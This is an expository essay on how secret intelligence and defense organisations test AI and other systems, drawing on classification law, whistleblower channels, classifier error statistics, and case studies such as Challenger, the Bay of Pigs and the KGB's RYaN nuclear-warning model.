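# Evaluation culture inside secret organizations that build AI systems

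## Secrecy, testing and dissent: the terms and the sources

Intelligence agencies and defense departments use artificial intelligence to sort intercepted messages, read satellite images, translate documents, draft reports and flag people or objects for a closer look. They build some of these systems themselves and buy others from contractors and, increasingly, from the companies that sell chatbots to the public. Evaluation is any organized attempt to learn how well and how safely a system works, including tests, reviews and audits. Anyone can try a public chatbot and publish what went wrong, but when a system runs on secret data, its test results are usually secret too, and few people may read or dispute them. The evaluation culture of such an organization consists of its habits as well as its rules about who runs the tests, who hears bad news and what happens to the employee who reports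 it.

The best-known American example is Osiris, a modest generative AI tool that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) developed. It writes annotated summaries of unclassified material, and analysts can ask its chatbot follow-up questions. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by 2024, according to an Associated Press (AP) story in Newsday. Officials would not tell the AP whether they used generative AI for anything big on classified networks. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) of Osiris, "That's the only one we have disclosed publicly."

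Later disclosures reveal a little more. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in 2026 that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, for jobs such as translation and processing large datasets. He also said it had used AI to produce its first autonomous intelligence report. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts search what it collects. Its cybersecurity chief said the tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*.

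### Who may read a test report

Every country has its own secrecy rules. The American ones are public, and the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the basic ones. Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they would expect from its release: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a set level. To get access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that a particular task requires that information.

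A compartment further restricts material within a classification level to people on an access list, and it typically protects one source or method of collection. A special access program applies the same principle to a whole project. Only a handful of cabinet-level officials and their deputies may set one up on their own authority. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its level are not enough. An agency head can limit access even within the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

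Test results naturally fall under these rules because officials may classify the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security, and a test report mostly describes those. Anyone who summarizes classified material must also carry its markings over to the new document, so a test on secret data normally produces a secret report.

Suppose an agency builds software that uses intercepted messages between freight agents to pick out shipping containers carrying smuggled weapons parts. A test team writes a report on how often the software errs. Because the report quotes the intercepts, the team marks it Top Secret and puts it in the compartment that protects them, which only people on an access list can read. The program manager and the contractor's engineers who are on the list read it. An engineer writing much the same software at a second agency can't, even though she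 holds a Top Secret clearance, because she isn't on the list. She has never heard of the report, so she is unlikely to ask for it. The customs officers who open the containers get container numbers but no error rates. A university statistician who might quickly spot the flaw in the test has no clearance. The agency could make him a cleared reviewer, an outside expert given a clearance to examine a secret program, but the agency decides whom to invite. The inspector general, an official inside the agency who audits it and takes complaints from staff, also has a claim to read the report, as do the intelligence committees of Congress, if someone tells them it exists.

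In large organizations, division of labor and hierarchy hide problems from the people inside, even without need-to-know rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Need-to-know rules add a legal duty to withhold information.

The order has safeguards against abuse. Officials may not classify information to conceal inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Employees who think the classification of information they hold is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, agencies must protect them from retribution, and an interagency panel hears appeals. These safeguards probably do little to keep a bad test result from being classified. A report that the container software misses half its targets is embarrassing but would also be useful to smugglers, so an official can classify it for the second reason and never mention the first. Also,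 only people already allowed to read the report can challenge its classification.

### Who runs the tests

Engineers usually begin with developmental tests, which the builder and the program office run during development to see whether the system meets its specification. For the container software, that could mean running it on a year of stored messages and counting errors. Operational tests come later and are more demanding. The intended users try the system under realistic conditions, with a backlog, bad connections and officers who may ignore the flags or trust them all. In the US Defense Department, each military service keeps a test organization outside the program office to run operational tests, and a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on major programs to the secretary and to Congress.

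CIA officials told vendors at an industry event not to assume that a product that works on unclassified systems will also work on the "high side", meaning classified networks cut off from the internet, ClearanceJobs reported. The agency has to test it again there, with fewer people able to help.

A red team attacks a system, plan or assessment to find its faults. Against the container software, it might plant false messages or reword real ones the way a careful smuggler would. Agencies use their own staff for this, borrow a team from another agency or hire a contractor. Independent review comes from inspectors general, congressional auditors and cleared reviewers. Strictly, an evaluator is independent only if its budget, career and access do not depend on the program it is judging. A red team that the program manager pays may be excellent, but it isn't independent. Independent evaluators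 can be hard to find inside a small compartment.

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, whether bought or built in-house. The House and Senate committees that negotiated the act described what they consider the minimum in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. They want agencies to document where training data came from, to keep testing after purchase, including in real-world conditions, and to state in advance what would lead them to retrain or retire a system. Their list doesn't include evaluation by anyone outside the agency. The committees also wrote a classified annex, which may contain stricter demands that outsiders can't check.

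Evaluators also face mission pressure, the pressure to field a system because people believe that delay costs lives or advantage. Officials' public statements about speed have changed quickly. In 2024 John Beieler, who led AI work for the Director of National Intelligence, told the AP that the agencies were not in "move-fast-and-break-things" mode on generative AI. By mid-2026 a presidential memorandum was urging them to speed up (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), and CIA Director John Ratcliffe was telling an audience, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." Ratcliffe argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will ‘take smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*), which is true but doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

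### Counting a classifier's errors

Many of these systems are classifiers: programs that sort cases into two groups, here suspicious and harmless. Say that 100,000 containers pass through a port and 100 of them hold weapons parts. The software produces these results:

| | Weapons parts | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

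The miss rate is the share of true cases that the software fails to flag (10 of 100, or 10 percent). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (999 of 99,900, or 1 percent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (90 of 1,089, or about 8 percent). Officers who open the flagged containers will find nothing in about eleven out of twelve, even though the software wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless ones.

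The rarity of the thing sought does this. With miss rate m, false alarm rate f, and p for the share of true cases among all cases,

precision = (1 − m)p / [(1 − m)p + f(1 − p)].

In a port where one container in ten holds weapons parts, the same software's precision rises to 91 percent. Readers can therefore learn very little from a false alarm rate alone, and even less from plain accuracy, because software that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9 percent of the containers in the table.

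The miss rate is harder to measure than precision. Officers can measure precision by opening the flagged containers. To count the ten misses, they would have to open the other 98,911 containers, or estimate the number from a large random sample. Secret programs often look for things that are rare and well hidden, so they may only be able to guess their miss rate.

Testers also have to keep training data, the examples from which a program learns, apart from test data, the examples on which they score it. If the same smuggling cases serve for both, the program may score well just by learning the name of one shipping company, then fail when the smugglers switch to another. When targets are rare, this separation leaves few cases for testing. An agency that knows of only 100 cases might train on 90 and test on 10, but a program that misses a quarter of all cases would still find all ten about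 one time in eighteen. Secrecy helps in one way, because a test set that outsiders have never seen, such as the classified benchmark that the NSA applies to commercial AI models, is much less likely to turn up in a model's training data.

### How a cleared employee can object

An engineer who thinks the container software is failing would normally tell a manager first. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the engineer can go to the agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 agencies, and then to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) describes how Congress created this route in stages from 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint meant for Congress is credible and counts as an "urgent concern". The agency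 head then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and following the agency head's instructions for protecting classified material. No court reviews how the agency handled the complaint.

The law protects reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not cover policy disputes or management disagreements. An engineer who believes that a 1 percent false alarm rate is too high has, on a plain reading, a management disagreement. The case is much stronger if the program office altered the figures, or if an official gave Congress false ones, because a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is itself an urgent concern. But disputes over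 evaluation are often weaker cases, about whether the test was realistic, whether the sample was big enough, or whether to wait another six months.

The 1998 law created a route for complaints but offered no protection from reprisal. A presidential directive added protection in 2012, Congress put it into statute in 2014, and contractors got specific cover only in 2018. Agencies may not fire or demote an employee, or revoke a clearance, in retaliation for a protected complaint, but they can still prevail by showing that they would probably have done the same anyway. Under the 2012 directive, an agency head must consider an inspector general's recommendation for corrective action but need not follow it. Members of the armed forces have a separate statute, and which channel a person can use depends on their employer. When someone alleged that a defense contractor had misused Top Secret information,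 the intelligence community's inspector general found that the complainant lacked standing because their employer was not part of the intelligence community. The inspector general sent the case to two law enforcement agencies and to the inspector general of the Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses.

That case appears in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026. The office received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none to Congress by that route. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people without standing, one was withdrawn and one was still open. The office also finished six reprisal investigations, upholding one complaint in part and none in full. Four of the six have case numbers from 2023. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the complaints were weak or the requirements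 are strict.

By law, the office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General may see any information it needs, regardless of classification or compartment, so its investigators could read the forty pages on the container software. But the Inspector General reported "substantive delays" in getting records, because the office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Director of National Intelligence's organization. It must often request them from units that are close to the people under investigation, or run by them.

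High classification can delay a complaint even when it gets through. In May 2025 the inspector general's office received a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, dates the first filing to mid-April. The complaint, which did not concern AI testing, alleged that someone had restricted an intelligence report for political purposes and that a legal office had failed to report a possible crime. In February 2026 the inspector general outlined the complaint in a letter to the intelligence committees and called the underlying report the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint, as KRDO reported.

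Analysts also have a milder instrument, the yearly surveys that the U.S. Congress ordered in its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). These cover whether intelligence staff see bias or politicization, and whether they raised it with an ombudsman. The surveys concern finished intelligence, so they would be poorly suited to an engineer's doubts about software.

The employee may not take the forty pages to a newspaper. Whistleblower law does not protect disclosing classified information to the press, and the nondisclosure agreement exposes the employee to criminal, civil and administrative penalties. Information stays classified even after someone else leaks it, so the same restrictions apply. Even unclassified criticism is risky. The Whistleblower Protection Act can shield other federal employees who share unclassified information with reporters, but it does not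 cover intelligence staff, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, points out. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained internally about a surveillance program and later spoke to a reporter, faced prosecution under the Espionage Act.

### How outsiders find out

Some information comes from the government itself. Agencies declassify old reviews, often after decades, and inspectors general publish their reports with classified material removed. Of the 30 recommendations in the inspector general's report for early 2026, 12 appear only as a note that the text is in the classified version, and the public description of one planned inspection gives its subject as "a sensitive IC program". Leaks supply whole documents, but rarely the other documents needed to put them in context. Lawsuits, including those under the Freedom of Information Act, force the release of some records,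 but an agency may classify a document even after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part in the decision. Journalists rely on all of these sources and on officials who talk to them.

Each kind of source is more likely to reveal failures than successes. Investigators open an inquiry because something went wrong. A person who risks prison to leak a document usually has a grievance or wants to raise an alarm, and a plaintiff needs an injury to sue. Editors have little reason to run a story about a classifier that works as specified. The agency has good reason to keep its successes secret, because a target who learns what the software catches will change habits. If ten of a hundred secret programs fail badly, and half of the failures but only one in thirty of the successes come out, the public hears of five failures and three successes and may conclude that most such programs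 fail. Documented cases can therefore show in detail how testing breaks down, but they give almost no idea how often it does. They are also likely to leave out less visible failures, such as a high miss rate that nobody measured.

By contrast, officials and vendors make favorable claims when they do speak. Mulchandani called Osiris a home run. According to the AP's story, the contractor Rhombus Power predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead "with 80% certainty". The story doesn't list the other forecasts the software made with the same confidence or say how many came true, so readers can't judge that figure.

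## What research on organizations says about testing in secret

Most documented cases of secret testing are failures, but secrecy may not have caused all of them, because organizations with few secrets also misread their own tests. Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "structural secrecy", spent ten years studying the best-known example, NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986.

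### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. On the evening before the launch, with 22°F forecast (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that the cold put the seals at risk. NASA launched anyway, and Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight with seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) argued that the press and the presidential commission were wrong to settle on the simple explanation that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers.

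Vaughan found that NASA gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-ring seals. When the seals came back damaged from early flights, engineers worked out what had happened, made a fix and flew again. One fix was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk, and new damage looked normal beside the damage it had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. It happened again with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank hit a wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how people at the agency had gradually redefined those hits as normal.

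Structural secrecy helped the habit last. A Thiokol engineer might have a thick file on one joint, while the officials who approved a launch had to consider hundreds of other components and mostly saw summaries. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of the book, describes knowledge scattered among separate groups and a culture in which people explained away unwanted test results.

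None of this requires classification, since NASA was largely an open agency. That openness is also why anyone knows about it. In December 1985 the organizers of a conference panel asked Vaughan for a paper on secrecy in organizations. Challenger exploded a month later, and public hearings followed on what she called "the most well-recorded disaster ever", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. If the case had been classified, Vaughan, a sociologist, could not have spent ten years studying it, and the first official explanation might have stood.

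Hindsight is a problem for Vaughan's idea. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, quoted on The Society Pages, point out that many shuttle parts performed imperfectly and that the working engineers knew they could never be sure of the risk. Every test program finds anomalies and accepts some of them. After a disaster, even the sensible decisions to accept an anomaly can look like normalization. Organizations can guard against this by writing down before a test what result would stop the program, much as the congressional intelligence committees want agencies to do for AI.

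### Who trusts a test result

The engineers Vaughan studied were close to the technology and still had doubts on the night before the launch. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, called it an oversimplification to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. He had developed the idea in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance.

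MacKenzie distinguishes three groups by their distance from the tests. People who produce the test results are fairly uncertain about them. People who are committed to the program but only use the results are much more confident. Outsiders, and insiders who back a rival technology, are very uncertain. Uncertainty is therefore lowest in the middle group, and MacKenzie calls this dip the certainty trough.

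Missile accuracy shows why the testers have doubts. No country has fired a nuclear missile at an enemy across the Arctic, so engineers have to infer its accuracy from test flights along other routes, using missiles and crews that are better prepared than they would be in a war. The engineers know how many assumptions they made. A general who is given only the average miss distance doesn't see those assumptions and has little reason to ask about them. People who favor bombers over missiles do ask, but people in the missile program can dismiss their questions as rivalry.

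There was a similar gap with VIPER, a microchip that the British Ministry of Defence developed in the 1980s for uses where an error could be dangerous. Its designers tried to prove mathematically that the chip matched its specification, because no set of tests can cover everything a chip might do. Newspapers and magazines hailed the chip as perfect. MacKenzie (1996) describes in *Knowing Machines* how computer scientists at Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, who understood what such a proof involves, sharply criticized the claim. A businessman who had licensed the technology and sold far fewer chips than he expected told his lawyers to sue the ministry, but his company failed before the case was heard.

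The trough is a rough sketch and can't be used for numerical estimates. MacKenzie's missile evidence is also limited, like most research on secret work, because his interviewees faced criminal penalties for revealing classified information and took care not to. In an interview published as Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), in *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, he said that he had found it morally impossible to accept these people's help and then condemn their work. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible, and secrecy ought to strengthen it, because people outside a compartment often receive its conclusions without the evidence. The customs officers in the container example got container numbers without error rates, which puts them in the trough.

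### A model in which secrecy helps

The best argument that secrecy can also help comes from *Secret Innovation* (2024), by the political scientists Joseph and Poznansky. They ask why agencies that discourage their staff from sharing ideas have still produced radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite. By secrecy they mostly mean internal secrecy, which lets a small team run early tests without its own managers knowing the details.

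The model has two players, a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea whose value is uncertain and could be negative. A pilot test gives a noisy signal of that value and may also improve the product. After the test, the manager decides whether to deploy. Testing and deploying both bring political damage, such as blame for wasted money or for harm to test subjects. Whoever authorizes a step takes the full damage from it, and the other player takes only a fraction x, for having worked at the same institution.

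In an open institution, a researcher needs her manager's permission to run a pilot, so the manager bears its full cost. In a secret institution, she can also run the pilot without telling him and bear that cost herself. If the result is good, she shows it to him, and he bears the full cost of deployment. Joseph and Poznansky call this cost passing.

Let k be the cost of the pilot and c the cost of deployment, the same for both players. Let λ be the chance that the pilot goes well enough for the manager to deploy, and v the expected value of the project if it does. The manager will approve an open pilot only if

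λ(v − c) > k.

The researcher will run a secret one if

λ(v − xc) > k.

Because x is less than 1, the researcher's condition is easier to meet. Take λ = 0.25, v = 20, c = 10, k = 3 and x = 0.2, and suppose that the idea looks too doubtful to deploy untested. The expected payoffs are:

| | Manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0 | 0 |
| Open pilot | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Secret pilot | 1.9 | 1.5 |

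The researcher would prefer an open test, but she runs the pilot in secret because the manager would refuse to allow it. Both end up better off than if nobody had tested the idea. They agree on what the project is worth and how bad its downsides are. She hides the test because secrecy lets them divide the blame, whereas most theories of delegation assume that a subordinate hides things because she wants something different from her boss.

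The manager also prefers not to know about the pilot, even if checking is free and perfectly reliable. If he discovers it and lets it continue, he takes on its full cost and expects to lose 0.5, so he would shut it down and get nothing. If he doesn't look, he expects to gain 1.9. Joseph and Poznansky describe this as a don't-ask-don't-tell arrangement. They add that a legislature may tolerate it for much the same reason, or because closer oversight could let secrets reach foreign spies.

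The cost sharing that made the researcher willing to run the test also makes her report less trustworthy. Only she has seen the result, so she can report whatever she likes. In the example, she bears 2 of the deployment cost and the manager bears 10. If the pilot shows that the project is worth 6, she gains from deployment and he loses, so she has a reason to exaggerate.

Joseph and Poznansky's answer is for the manager to pick what they call an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who cares little about the controversy of the research but a great deal about a failed deployment. In the example, she bears only a fifth of the losses from deployment, so she would have to be five times as sensitive to them as the manager is to be fully honest. They show that the manager can still rationally trust someone less well matched if the results that would tempt her to lie are unlikely enough. The quality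 of secret testing then depends on one person's character. An independent evaluator would be another remedy, but the model doesn't include one.

The historical evidence is mixed. CORONA, the first US reconnaissance satellite, began as an Air Force project that was hidden from outsiders but open internally. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody should build even a mockup without his approval. He disliked unproven technology and was under orders to save money, and he refused to let serious development start. Staff then proposed to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA, which is roughly how the satellite got built. This fits the model well, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also changed many minds in Washington about satellites, and Joseph and Poznansky treat the months after it as a separate case. It is therefore hard to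 tell how much of the success was due to secrecy.

The other main case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put a chemist named Sidney Gottlieb in charge and exempted the initial $300,000 from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave people LSD without their knowledge. One of them, a civilian Army employee named Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window within weeks. Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter, but it didn't affect Gottlieb's career, and the experiments continued. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the substances were "too unpredictable" for operational use.

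Joseph and Poznansky treat Gottlieb as an unscrupulous patriot who honestly reported failure. But it took him nearly a decade to do so, and the people harmed appear in the model only as a source of political trouble. They also concede that Gottlieb never explained why he kept the worst details from his superiors. According to one account they cite, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, might have had the project stopped in 1957 if anyone had told him about it. Four years later, he got a much closer look at another secret project.

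### The Bay of Pigs

On April 17, 1961, about 1,500 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. The operation depended on a forecast that the landing would set off an uprising, and the CIA's handling of that forecast is unusually well documented. CIA director Allen Dulles asked Kirkpatrick to find out what the agency had done wrong. *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* drew on interviews with about 125 employees.

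The branch that ran the project already had a section for collecting and reporting intelligence on Cuba. In September 1960 the branch chief set up a second intelligence unit of four officers under the Marine colonel who was planning the invasion. This unit received reports from across the government and interpreted them. Its officers were working day and night on the landing, and Kirkpatrick thought nobody could expect them to be fully objective about its chances of success.

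Compartments kept other people from checking the planners' work. The chief of the older intelligence section could not enter the project's war room for security reasons. He had no clearance for aerial photographs, and in the final weeks his section could not read the incoming operational cables. The officers who ran agents inside Cuba never saw the plan for the strike. The project also did not tell the Cuban resistance when the landing would happen. Kirkpatrick wrote that the resistance therefore could hardly have risen up "even if there had been 100,000 of them".

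Evidence against the forecast was available elsewhere in the government. The most authoritative US estimates put Castro's forces at 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militiamen. Kirkpatrick saw a clear warning to stop and reappraise in studies by the agency's central analysts. The planners' figures for the opposition, however, rose. On March 11 they wrote of about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. By April 12 they were reporting "nearly 7,000 insurgents", without specifying how many were guerrillas. Kirkpatrick said that a disinterested specialist should have interpreted the intelligence. He recommended that the Board of National Estimates, or another body with no part in clandestine operations, evaluate every future plan of this kind.

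Secrecy rules were only part of the problem. The agency's own review committee never examined the project. The chief of operations for the clandestine service heard at least two warnings about mismanagement and chose not to get involved. Mission pressure was also high because staff were exhausted, the exiles were restless and the rainy season was close. American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' training for more than three months, yet the project still hid its plan from colleagues who could have criticized it.

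The operators rejected Kirkpatrick's findings. Tracy Barnes, an aide to the clandestine service's chief, Richard Bissell, argued in a formal reply that the plan had never had a fair test, because President Kennedy cancelled the air strikes meant to destroy Castro's planes on the morning of the landing. Michael Warner, in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (1998), thought Kirkpatrick and Barnes had both missed the main point. He followed the historian Piero Gleijeses, who found that the White House expected the exiles to escape into the hills as guerrillas if things went badly, while the CIA assumed Kennedy would send in American troops. Warner added that Bissell probably expected assassins to have killed Castro before the landing. The project's officers knew nothing of that plot, so they could not have known how much of Bissell's optimism came from it.

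Few people could learn from any of this at the time, since the agency made only 20 copies of the survey. According to a distribution list in the papers of the CIA (1961), Kirkpatrick's first copy went to the incoming director, John McCone, three days before Dulles got his. This annoyed both men and made it easy for the survey's critics to question Kirkpatrick's motives. A CIA history in AARC Library's *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (2016) says that even an official account of the inspector general's office got the facts about it wrong. According to Scout Archives' *The Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation and Associated Documents*, the public first saw the survey in February 1998, after 36 years in a safe and a two-year effort by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

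### Groupthink and its critics

By then the Bay of Pigs was already famous as a case of groupthink, in which members of a close group value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plan. The psychologist Irving Janis had used it as a leading example in 1972. According to a summary in the magazine Astronomy, he listed eight symptoms of groupthink, including overconfidence, collective rationalization, self-censorship and stereotyping outsiders. Janis found these symptoms among Kennedy's advisers. Arthur Schlesinger, for example, opposed the invasion in writing but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy privately told him to stop pressing the point.

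Groupthink and compartments would call for different remedies. Giving someone the job of objecting can help a president whose advisers have the facts but keep quiet, but it will do little if the people with the facts are not in the room. Kirkpatrick's evidence, at least inside the CIA, fits compartments and a confused chain of command better than a craving for harmony. Some people did object. The Marine colonel had recommended abandoning the operation unless it got adequate air support, and on the last evening he and the project chief told Bissell that cancelling the strikes would be disastrous. The secretary of state offered to let Bissell call the president, but Bissell declined.

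Later researchers have doubted the explanation for the White House too. In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer used newly declassified records to argue that Kennedy was mostly making political calculations, including how much it would hurt him to cancel a plan he had inherited from Eisenhower. Gleijeses's account also fits Janis's theory poorly, since it describes two groups with incompatible assumptions that neither stated. Laboratory experiments have given the theory only mixed support, and its symptoms are broad enough to match many bad decisions after the fact. Social scientists also found them in the Challenger launch, until Vaughan's book persuaded many readers that there was a different explanation. Janis may still be right that Kennedy's advisers censored themselves, but it seems unlikely that franker meetings alone would have prevented the mistake.

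### Four predictions

These studies yield some predictions about secret AI systems that the documented cases can test:

1. When a system fails, someone inside the organization will have had evidence of the fault, and the people who decided to field it will not have seen that evidence. This follows from structural secrecy and from the Bay of Pigs. It would be wrong about a case where the decision makers read the bad result and went ahead anyway, or where nobody ran a test that could have found the fault.
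2. After a disappointing test, the organization will be more likely to relax its standard than to stop the program. A success criterion that changed between the test and the report would be good evidence of normalization. An early cancellation would count against it.
3. Program managers and senior users will express more confidence in a system than the people who tested it. The certainty trough also implies strong doubts among supporters of a rival system, so a critic's stake in a competitor is a poor reason to ignore the criticism.
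4. Small secret teams will sometimes build useful systems that their managers would have refused to approve in the open, and will drop the ideas that test badly. This is the prediction favorable to secrecy. A working prototype that a team built without asking would support it, and a program that ran on for years after failing its own tests would count against it. Because successes so rarely come out, even one or two clear examples should carry some weight.

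## The KGB's computer model for predicting nuclear attack

The earliest case that can test these predictions is the Soviet Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told a conference of its senior officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He ordered them to watch for signs of an attack. Officers abroad worked from long lists of indicators. At headquarters, a computer model scored Soviet strength relative to American strength to show when the gap had become dangerous.

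The Soviet files remain closed. The fullest account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), a panel that advised the American president on intelligence. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015) published the review after a 12-year fight for its release, with some passages still blacked out. Other evidence comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which helped the KGB with RYaN, and from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and defected in 1985.

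### Scoring one superpower against the other

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979, according to the advisory board. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one. The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The board never saw them, but it heard that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the State Planning Committee sent classified figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

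The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at a fixed value of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. Some in the KGB at first expected technological progress to raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage of the review mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of crossing that threshold. But the board found no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores it received every month.

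The Soviet Union's weakness was real in at least one respect. American simulations that the board thought resembled the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to achieve their wartime objectives. But the KGB's analysts also assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, an assumption they could not test with data on Soviet coal or currency. The board suspected that a numerical score particularly appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

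### What officers abroad had to look for

Andropov gave a special KGB institute until November 1981 to define the task and prepare instructions for officers abroad. Its staff asked for more time and didn't get it. Some field officers thought the rush had produced badly conceived requirements.

The KGB would have preferred to learn of an American decision to attack from a spy, but it had no agent close enough to the president, so it watched for signs that anyone could see or count. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of translated Stasi files with commentary, describes a February 1983 telegram to London that set out seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including checks on blood banks and on the heads of churches and banks. The list eventually grew to 292 indicators, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy.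 Some were sensible. For example, the KGB had identified the special aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others were odder, such as movements of jewelry and rare paintings, or the mass slaughter of cattle.

Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three commentators, thinks the institute had little experience with warning intelligence and reused the lessons of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. His earlier monograph for the CIA (1997) also traced RYaN to memories of that attack. An army in 1941 needed weeks to mobilize, but in the 1980s about a third of American nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a surprise attack might have required few visible preparations. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, made this point to the East Germans in August 1984, when the indicators had been in use for more than a year.

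### How doubters produced alarming reports

From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Reports of finding nothing could have been useful evidence, but headquarters rewarded officers for finding things. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near, and two told their chief that Moscow was wrong. They still sent whatever fitted the list. The officers reported as if they shared Moscow's belief but did not come to share it, so groupthink is a poor description of their behavior.

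The London office was required to report blood drives, so it sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors. In March 1984 headquarters praised that report as especially interesting. The same month, the London chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The office had found the story in a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London hadn't used for over three years. KGB field reports usually omitted specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell whether the information came from a newspaper or a spy. A junior officer soon sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC.

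Headquarters asked officers for signs of war, and they sent items that matched the request. Headquarters read these items without sources or context. They seemed to confirm its original fear, so it asked for more. The advisory board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Asking officers only for signs of war corrupts the data even when every item is true, as with the campaign for blood donors in London.

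A report is evidence of an attack only if officers are more likely to send it when an attack is coming than when it isn't. An officer who forwards every donor campaign will send the same report in either case, so it should not change anyone's mind. A long list of indicators also produces more false alarms. Suppose that each of the 292 indicators has a 1 percent chance of an innocent match in any month, independently of the others. Headquarters should expect about three matches a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁹², or about 95 percent.

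Officers also had more reason to report a threat than to dismiss one. In January 1984 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told a conference that the service must not fail to notice preparations for an attack. Missing them would be a catastrophe, while an officer who sent a false alarm faced no penalty. False alarms were still dangerous, because Soviet doctrine favored striking first if war seemed certain.

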